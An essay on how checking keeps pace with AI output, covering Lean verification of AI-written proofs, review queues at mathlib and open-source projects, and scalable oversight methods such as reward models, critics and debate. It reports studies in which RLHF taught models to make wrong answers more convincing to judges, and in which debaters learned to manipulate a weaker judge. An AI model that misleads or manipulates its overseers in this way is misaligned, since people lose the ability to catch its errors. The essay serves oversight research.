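Mathematicians also rely on more results than they can personally verify, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Language models have made it worse by producing long arguments that look right. In June 2026, an international group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the declaration lists unreliable results as one of five risks, because a proof can look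 convincing without being correct.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013, can check a proof in place of a human reader. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from what came before, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone can follow it.

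People do have to trust the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, notes in a set of slides that the kernel is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. Independent checking is a useful precaution because Lean has had at least one bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions such a bug and explains what people still need to check when a model has written the code.

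Above all, checkers need to check the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but would never accept a proof of it.

That mistake is fairly harmless because the missing proof reveals it. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be trivially true because no such *n* exists. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the author could announce that a computer had checked Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader would have to look at the statement to notice the problem.

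### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

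About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because all three withdrawals came from one error. An error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

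Lean can only check what the code covers. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code doesn't state the main result. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls "already an impressive achievement", but doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the paper alongside a successful Lean check could easily assume that the check applied to the main result.

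In other cases the mismatch is subtler. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that many of the release's written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways" and that most of the written versions are impenetrable. By mid-November, people had not systematically compared the two versions of many of the papers. The Xena Project had no reason to expect such comparisons to turn up mistakes.

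A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a correct argument that they can't follow. For example, an OpenAI model found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have solutions that become infinite in finite time. Avigad and colleagues describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that the result is correct, because a Lean proof came with it. They value such a proof much less than one that people can learn from.

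### How long it takes to read a statement

For many theorems, this remaining task is small. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes probably being the worst student in a colleague's Lean course. After about ten hours of lessons, Taylor could still check confidently that language models had stated Taylor's own results correctly in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in the same field have now verified papers this way. They have the advantage of knowing exactly what their theorems are supposed to say.

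Checking a theorem's formal statement takes much longer if it depends on definitions that nobody has checked. Mathematicians usually build on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that volunteers have reviewed. If mathlib defines every term in a theorem, a reader may need to check only a few new lines. But mathlib doesn't yet cover everything. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code just to state the problem.

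The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions an expert would need to check. At 100 lines an hour, checking those definitions would take 56 hours, compared with over 2,500 hours for all the code. Lean saves most of the reading, but 56 hours is still more than most volunteers can spare for one submission.

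As of November, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reassuring for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, but less so for a surprising new one, because readers couldn't tell as easily whether the theorem was really surprising or a definition was wrong.

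Running the check can also be a burden. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why mathlib still has a queue

Work submitted to mathlib has to pass Lean's checks first, so reviewers never have to look for gaps in a proof. The volunteers still have a backlog, which suggests that finding errors is not the main work of reviewing. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* calls the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth", with about 300 pull requests waiting. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a median wait of around two weeks.

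The reviewers mainly decide whether new material belongs in a library that other people will build on. They look at whether a theorem is general enough, whether the library already has something similar, and whether others will be able to find and use it. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) pointed out, well before language models could write useful proofs, that Lean could easily check outside contributions for logical consistency, but people had to check that the contributions fitted in with the rest of the library. For example, mathlib labels certain results so that Lean will use them automatically to simplify expressions. A correct result with the wrong label can cause problems in other proofs.

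Correct code can even be useless to the people who receive it. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a volunteer project on the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions. Avigad and colleagues report that the volunteers tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case, found this more trouble than it was worth, and discarded the code. They then redid the work, still with a lot of help from AI.

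Anyone may comment on a Mathlib pull request, and a group of designated reviewers can recommend it for merging, but the final decision rests with about 30 maintainers, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025). Most maintainers also have teaching or other duties. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, set a target of answering within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. No one seems to have published whether it met the target.

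AI tools appear to be adding to the review queue. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes an upward trend in open pull requests, but found no statistics tracking it over time. The post also discusses a proposal by the Lean experts Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a separate library called "merely true". Any account with an identifiable owner could add anything that Lean accepts, without human review. If a new version of Lean broke a file, the library would delete the file until someone repaired it. This would spare mathlib's reviewers the work, but users would have to sort through duplicates and awkward definitions themselves.

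A project called Tau Ceti keeps the review step but has AI do it. Mathematicians choose what the project should cover, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every pull request against published criteria, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Tau Ceti describes itself as an experiment. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is part of Tau Ceti's library, so AI has reviewed the definitions it uses, but perhaps no human has reviewed them carefully yet.

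### How well AI reviewers judge mathlib's submissions

Xie and colleagues tested whether AI could do the part of mathlib's reviewing that Lean can't. They collected versions of real pull requests that had passed mathlib's automatic checks. Some were versions that mathlib accepted, and the others were earlier versions that the contributor later revised or versions that mathlib never merged. They then asked AI systems to decide whether each version was ready to merge, without showing them the reviewers' discussion.

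The most reliable system was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4. It could read the rest of the library and received mathlib's style guidance, the contributor's description and the results of other automatic checks. The table shows its verdicts on 500 ready and 500 unready versions, calculated from the percentages Xie and colleagues report.

| Codex's verdict | Ready versions | Unready versions |
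|---|---|---|
| Ready | 460 | 415 |
| Not ready | 23 | 60 |
| Uncertain or unusable | 17 | 25 |

Codex approved 92% of the ready versions and 83% of the unready ones. Of the 875 versions it approved, 53% were ready. A maintainer who picked a version at random would have had a 50% chance of getting a ready one, so Codex's approval was almost useless. Its rejections were more useful, since 72% of the versions it rejected were unready. But it rejected only 83 out of 1,000, so a maintainer who sent those back unread would have saved little time.

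More information didn't help. Codex caught 14.6% of the unready versions when it had only the code and the style guidance, and 12% when it had everything. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, also caught 12%. But nearly half its answers were unusable, mostly because it ran out of time or made formatting errors, so its result is a weaker measure of its judgement.

These figures don't measure how many bugs an AI reviewer would miss, because an "unready" version may have needed only a better name for a theorem. Contributors also sometimes abandon a good pull request, but leaving out the versions that mathlib never merged hardly changed the results. Xie and colleagues didn't test human experts on the same material, so nobody knows how well a mathlib reviewer would do without the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models with much stronger ones.

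AI reviewers are probably better at finding faults than at judging whether a change belongs in a project. For instance, most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in curl were real problems, but few were actually vulnerabilities. Tests such as SWRBench and Sphinx measure how well AI reviews ordinary software, but a model may perform differently on mathlib.

AI can also do some of the work that follows a review. Rahman and colleagues cite a study at Google in which developers used machine-written edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. In another study, a system correctly converted up to 31% of comments into code changes. A reviewer can usually check such an edit quickly because they have just explained what it should do.

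### Agents that sort, reproduce and fix

Some projects now use teams of AI agents for most of the steps before a merge decision. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how the software company Vercel did this for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. One of Vercel's agents tries to reproduce a reported bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews the fix. A person then decides whether to merge it.

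Four weeks after launch, Vercel said the system wrote 25–35% of the pull requests the project merged and closed 70–80% of issues. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the quantity of work, not its quality. An agent may close an issue because it fixed the bug or because it failed to reproduce a real one. Vercel could estimate how often the second happens by having people examine a random sample of the closed issues.

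Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, argues that the company's own agents deserve more trust than those that outsiders use. If an agent with particular instructions has fixed a certain type of bug many times, the maintainers have a record to judge it by, which they lack for an unknown contributor's agent. Relying on this record is a sensible way to save reviewing time, but the record is useful only if maintainers checked the fixes carefully. If they stop looking closely because past fixes seemed fine, they also stop collecting evidence about new ones.

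The Astro project, which makes a tool for building websites, uses AI agents to sort and reproduce reported bugs and suggest fixes. It then asks the person who reported the bug to confirm that the fix works before a maintainer looks at it. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, says that for five years issues arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this changed within six months. Asking the reporter takes no time from the maintainers and brings in someone who has seen the problem. The reporter may not notice if the fix breaks something else, so the maintainers still need to review it.

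Schott's newer project, Flue, no longer accepts pull requests from outsiders. It automatically closes them and turns them into bug reports or discussions, and the maintainers then have their own agents write any code. Outsiders can still point out what needs doing, which is often the most valuable part of a contribution. But they no longer revise code with a maintainer, which used to prepare some of them to become maintainers.

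### When people approve because an agent approved

Lamb worries that maintainers merge code because an agent approved it, which would be a serious problem if Codex's results at mathlib were typical. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Among those that do, agents do a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently. These findings don't settle how often maintainers rely on an agent's approval when they merge code.

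A second piece of evidence is weaker because it is third-hand. Whatschat's *Navigating the Surge of AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a repost of a GitHub article, describes a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*. The study found that agsent-written code repeated existing code more often than human code did, but reviewers felt better about approving it. This suggests that reviewers can be too easily satisfied, but it doesn't suggest that another agent's approval was the reason.

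A project could measure how an agent's approval affects its human reviewers by hiding the agent's verdict from a random half of them and counting the defects that each half lets through. No one appears to have published such an experiment on open-source maintainers.

A second reviewer helps less when it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 out of 1,000 defects. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, so 10 defects (1%) get past both. If the second misses half of those 100, 50 defects (5%) get through. If both have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches none of them, and all 100 (10%) get through.

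Errors are likely to overlap when the same model writes the code, the tests and the review. A model that read "£50 or more" as "more than £50" when writing the code may well make the same mistake when writing the tests. Using a different model may help, but perhaps less than expected if both learned from similar material. People and models can also share blind spots, because a clear and confident explanation may persuade both. AI laboratories need to consider this overlap when they use AI critics to help human judges during training.

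Even if the errors are independent, adding an AI reviewer can let more defects through if people check less carefully as a result. Suppose a maintainer misses 10% of defects, and an AI reviewer that misses 30% looks at every change first. If the maintainer fixes whatever the AI finds and then checks as carefully as before, only 3% of defects get through. If the maintainer merges whatever the AI approves, 30% get through, three times as many as with no AI. The figure is back to 10% if the maintainer merges about a quarter of the approved changes unchecked and checks the rest as carefully as before. An overloaded project might accept more defects than this in return for a shorter queue, but its maintainers should make that choice deliberately.

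Projects can reduce the risk by involving someone with a fresh view. A developer who asks an agent to write a change to OpenRefine, a volunteer-run tool for cleaning data, can't supply any of the approvals needed to merge it, according to the OpenRefine forum's *Pull Request (PR) review protocol*. A contributor there has also suggested that the developer should review the change before asking anyone else to. Lamb has started reviewing pull requests that others have already approved and asking for changes where the code is unclear. In one, long comments hid what the code did. Lamb asked the author to read the comments and explain them in the author's own words, and after a few rounds the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

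## What scalable oversight methods require of their human judges

AI laboratories also use machines to reduce how much people have to check. Most scalable oversight methods try to do this by getting more out of each human judgement, for example by training a model to predict what a person would say or having an AI system point out possible mistakes. But each method still needs human judges at some point, and the methods differ in how fast and how carefully those judges have to work.

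The times in this table come from particular experiments, and harder tasks could take much longer.

| Method | What the judge sees | Judgements needed | Time for each | If the judge is hurried or fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and a reward model | Two outputs to compare, or one to rate | 700 to 5,500 in early experiments | 3–5 seconds for short video clips | The system learns to produce whatever wins approval |
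| AI critiques | An output and a list of its possible faults | One for each output reviewed | About 50 minutes to review a piece of code | The judge accepts invented faults, or misses what the critic missed |
| Debate | Two models' arguments for opposite answers | One verdict per debate | About 9 minutes | A persuasive model wins with a false answer |
| Splitting up tasks | One small part of a task, or the answers to several parts | One for each part that a person handles | Depends on the size of the parts | An error in one part can spoil the final answer |
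| Training on weaker labels | Ordinary examples to label | One fixed set of labels | Depends on the task | The stronger model may copy consistent mistakes |

### Ratings and reward models

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries things out and gets a numerical reward for doing well. A person could score every attempt, but the system may need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. The system then practised using the reward model's scores.

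Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the better one. The reward model gave the clips scores r₁ and r₂, and turned these into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

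Each comparison took a person 3–5 seconds. Each robot task needed about 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, so people spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a task. They judged less than 1% of what the system did. On the robot tasks, the system did nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Laboratories later used the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

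The method saves a lot of human time, but the judges have to keep working throughout training. As the system improves, it starts to behave in ways that the reward model's training data doesn't include. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play Pong in endless rallies, neither losing points nor scoring. Uneven timing may also do harm. One simulated robot improved irregularly because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule for judging.

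The reward model allows for some careless judging by including a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but it has no such allowance for mistakes that judges make consistently. Longer outputs also take longer to judge, which offsets much of the time saved. At 4 seconds each, 5,500 comparisons take about 6 hours, but at 10 minutes each they take over 900 hours.

### When training rewards what looks right

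*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgements makes wrong answers more convincing. Of the two small language models it used, one answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers used reward models trained on human judgements for the questions and imitated a human judge for the programs. People in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a much larger set.

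The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
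| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Judges spent at least as long checking the trained models' work, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions and slightly more time on programs from the trained one. That model's code was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but failed the first test a judge wrote.

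Readers on Stack Overflow also missed polished errors, but in this experiment the training made errors harder to notice. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

The experiment shows less about the effect of time pressure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read carefully in three minutes. All the judges had the same limits, so we can't tell how many errors they would have caught with an hour. Giving more time to the people whose ratings train the reward model may not be enough, since the task-specific reward model learned from people with no time limit. Both language models were very small by current standards.

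### Critics that point out mistakes

A judge who can't find mistakes alone might recognise them once an AI critic points them out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. To test it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and kept a description of each one.

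Other contractors reviewed the same code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, yet CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers thought this was mostly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of comments was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false ones. Contractors who saw CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They weren't more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so their main contribution was removing false alarms, much as curl's maintainers did with Anthropic's scanner.

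McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic found a problem, people reviewed the answer again and substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in only 6% of cases. Some of the difference arises because the critic had picked out the more doubtful answers, but picking them out is also what makes the critic useful.

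These results measure how thorough the reviews were. They don't show that a critic lets a person review more code in a day, and someone who needs 50 minutes per review can do fewer than ten. The researchers also didn't train a new model on the improved reviews, so we don't know how much better that model would have been.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A laboratory can save more time by showing people only a minority of the outputs. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and groups of people voting 80.6%.

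The AI rater was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only these 280 sentences to people and using the AI rater's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people could see the AI rater's search results and the quotations it had selected.

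Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdict as well didn't help. They did better when it was right but worse when it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. In a later round, unassisted raters had become more accurate with practice. The quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Raters judged about 25 sentences an hour when they had the whole set, and about 15 an hour when they had only the harder ones. If each sentence needs six ratings, rating all 1,918 sentences takes about 460 hours, while rating only the 280 harder ones takes about 110. But then no human judge sees the other 1,638, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI rater was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Judges can keep up under this method only if the AI system identifies most of the cases it is likely to get wrong.

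### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth, because the opposing model can point out the lie's weakest part.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The debaters wrote up to 900 words over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

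Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier work, people who read the whole story were right 89% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

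The human judges worked in good conditions. The researchers chose 21 of 30 candidates after a training phase and gave them four weeks to answer 47 questions each in the final test. Over the whole project, the judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than 9 minutes each. They could also rely on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

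*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments without marked quotations. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while after consultancy it was about 50%, the same as guessing. The 507 participants were split among five arrangements, so each of these figures comes from about a hundred people.

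Even after the debate, judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but each verdict then took several people's time. Discussing the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy further.

Replacing human judges with AI would save that time, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. In the same study, debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge and possibly made Claude Sonnet 4 a less accurate one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for claims about COVID-19. Debate made human judges more accurate there too, but AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate, at 78.5% against 70.1% for the humans.

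Training models through debate could also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to manipulate the judge. Another study they cite found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developers wanted) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

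### Judges who already know the AI's answer

A judge often knows which answer the AI system prefers and that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this situation. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall. In the second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

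The same paper re-examines a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who asked the model more than one question were less likely to get the right answer. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy takes little time, but it helps less as models learn more of what people know, and it doesn't help people catch mistakes they wouldn't have recognised anyway.

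### How little of a debate a judge needs to read

Debate could in theory require very little of a judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits (0s or 1s) of a debate a judge has to read to reach the correct verdict.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a calculation with a million simple steps. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob then either accepts her work or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so an honest Bob can always find one. If her work is correct, Bob has nothing to point to. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

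log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a calculation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits. Bob needs 20 to identify a step, and three more give Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

The result assumes that debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models behave this way. In a real dispute, the two sides may not agree on what the steps are, and an expert may need an hour to understand one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also looks for debates that need few human judgements. It represents the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it and, unlike a person, never gets tired or falls behind.

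*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption that people never make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a verdict rests on a single check that each judge gets wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote of three judges would reduce the error rate to 2.8% if their mistakes were independent, but it would triple the work.

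These methods reduce the work in each debate but don't limit the number of debates. If a laboratory needed verdicts on 10,000 debates a week and each took 9 minutes, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, it would need 1,500 hours of judging a week, or about 38 people working full time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to narrow their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This should make each verdict easier, but a judge would still have to give one for every debate.

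### Splitting a task into smaller ones

A judge who can't assess a whole task may be able to assess its parts. In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can better help with the next, harder question. Recursive reward modelling, a related idea, uses reward models to help train more capable ones. McAleese and colleagues describe AI critiques as only the first step in this process, and say they don't know when a second would be appropriate.

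Suppose someone has to judge a long safety analysis. They split it into three questions, split each of those into three, and do this four times in all. That makes 121 questions, counting the original, which would take a person about 10 hours at 5 minutes each. The method has the model do most of this work, so people split and combine only enough for the model to learn from. They have to keep supplying examples as the questions get harder, and they can fall behind if the model moves on to new kinds of question faster than they can work through them.

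Small errors can add up across the 121 answers. If each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 30% of the time. Accuracy may be higher in real tasks, because someone who combines three answers can notice that one doesn't fit. But a judge who sees only the parts may not notice that the original split left out an important question. Similarly, Lean can check a proof but not whether the theorem says what its author meant.

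### Training a strong model on weaker labels

*Confirmation bias* summarises work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for a human judge in a future where AI systems have more knowledge than people. Researchers hope that the strong model already has the knowledge the task requires, so that even imperfect labels are enough to show it what people want.

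This method puts the least time pressure on judges, because they can label a fixed set of examples before training starts. Random mistakes may do little harm, because they follow no simple rule that the model could learn. But if hurried judges always prefer the longer answer, a strong model can easily learn that preference along with the task. People also need a way to tell whether the training worked. If they can't judge the strong model's answers to hard questions, good results on easy ones may mislead them.

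Judges could also oversee strong models through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games between AI overseers and the models they oversaw to estimate how often this would work. They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess. On the usual version of the scale, a player 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91% against the weaker player.

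With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game where some players hide their roles), 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further when the models being overseen were stronger. The overseers were AI systems, so the results don't reflect the tiredness and backlogs that would probably make human judges less reliable.

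### Is checking easier than producing?

All these methods rely to some extent on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who worked on CriticGPT, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

Some mathematical problems are far harder to solve than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly.

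*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post that started a debate on AI alignment forums, objects that it is circular to use NP problems as evidence that checking is easier than solving. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so they are not evidence about other problems. The post gives an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

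One reply is that judges don't need a method that works for every program, because they can reject a program they don't understand and ask for a simpler one. This works if the AI system can do the task in a way that is easy to check, as it often can with a short function or a mathematical proof. Supporters also point out that managers and customers routinely judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

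Critics answer that people mostly check what is easy to check. A customer can see whether an app works but not whether it is secure, because an attacker needs only one weakness, so a checker has to rule out all of them. People are also easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Supporters accept that some properties are hard to check, but they don't accept that checking is therefore usually as hard as producing the work.

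The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Leike's example is about confirming a particular fault, which is often quick. Showing that a program has no serious faults can take longer than writing it, just as a Wikipedia editor can find one unsupported claim much faster than they can verify a whole article. Critic models and debate are meant to reduce the judge's task to confirming particular faults by having another model look for them. That works only if this model finds the important ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models became better critics but also produced output that was harder to criticise.

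Judges may not keep up with an AI system even if checking work is always easier than producing it. The claim that checking is easier usually compares the time a person needs to check something with the time the same person would need to produce it. But a backlog forms when the AI system produces work faster than people can check it. Suppose an engineer needs 10 hours to write a program and 1 hour to check one, while a model writes one in 6 minutes. In a 40-hour week, the model writes 400 programs and the engineer can check only 40.

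### Judges under time pressure

Wen and colleagues set strict time limits but never varied them. The other experiments with human judges measured how long people took or gave them plenty of time. No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly gave judges using a scalable oversight method different amounts of time, or a growing queue, and measured how many more errors they made. So we don't know how quickly accuracy falls when judges have too much to do, or whether it falls less with debate than with critiques.

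The closest evidence is *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a small observational study of three research teams working to a deadline. All three reported trouble taking in what their AI tools produced. One wrote that it had "No time to consume AI generated results". Another stopped using AI to design its experiment, the one stage at which it couldn't have undone a mistake. The teams logged 33 interactions with AI. They recorded accepting one result, modifying five and rejecting none, but didn't record what they did with the other 27. This doesn't show that they used those 27 results unchecked, and the study had no comparison group with more time.

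*Queue & AI* suggests that organisations could measure, in their own work, when each task arrives, how much effort a reviewer spends on it, which errors the reviewer flags and how much has to be redone later. It also points out that long waits change how much work people send, so an experiment that gives judges a fixed set of tasks would miss this effect.

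## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight, and which do not

There are no published experiments on overloaded judges, so the best available record of what happens when checkers fall behind comes from the volunteer communities. That record may not fully apply to an AI laboratory, which has several advantages over those communities.

### What a laboratory can control

Curl's maintainers can't stop strangers from running AI tools on their code, but a laboratory can slow down its own model or switch it off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises for reward) for several weeks. Most training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

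A limit on one model may not reduce the total amount of work, though. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power going to training runs with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers gave more computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI wanted only to contain one model, but a laboratory that wants to match output to checking capacity would have to limit all its models together. arXiv's limit per person has a similar gap, because co-authors can take turns submitting.

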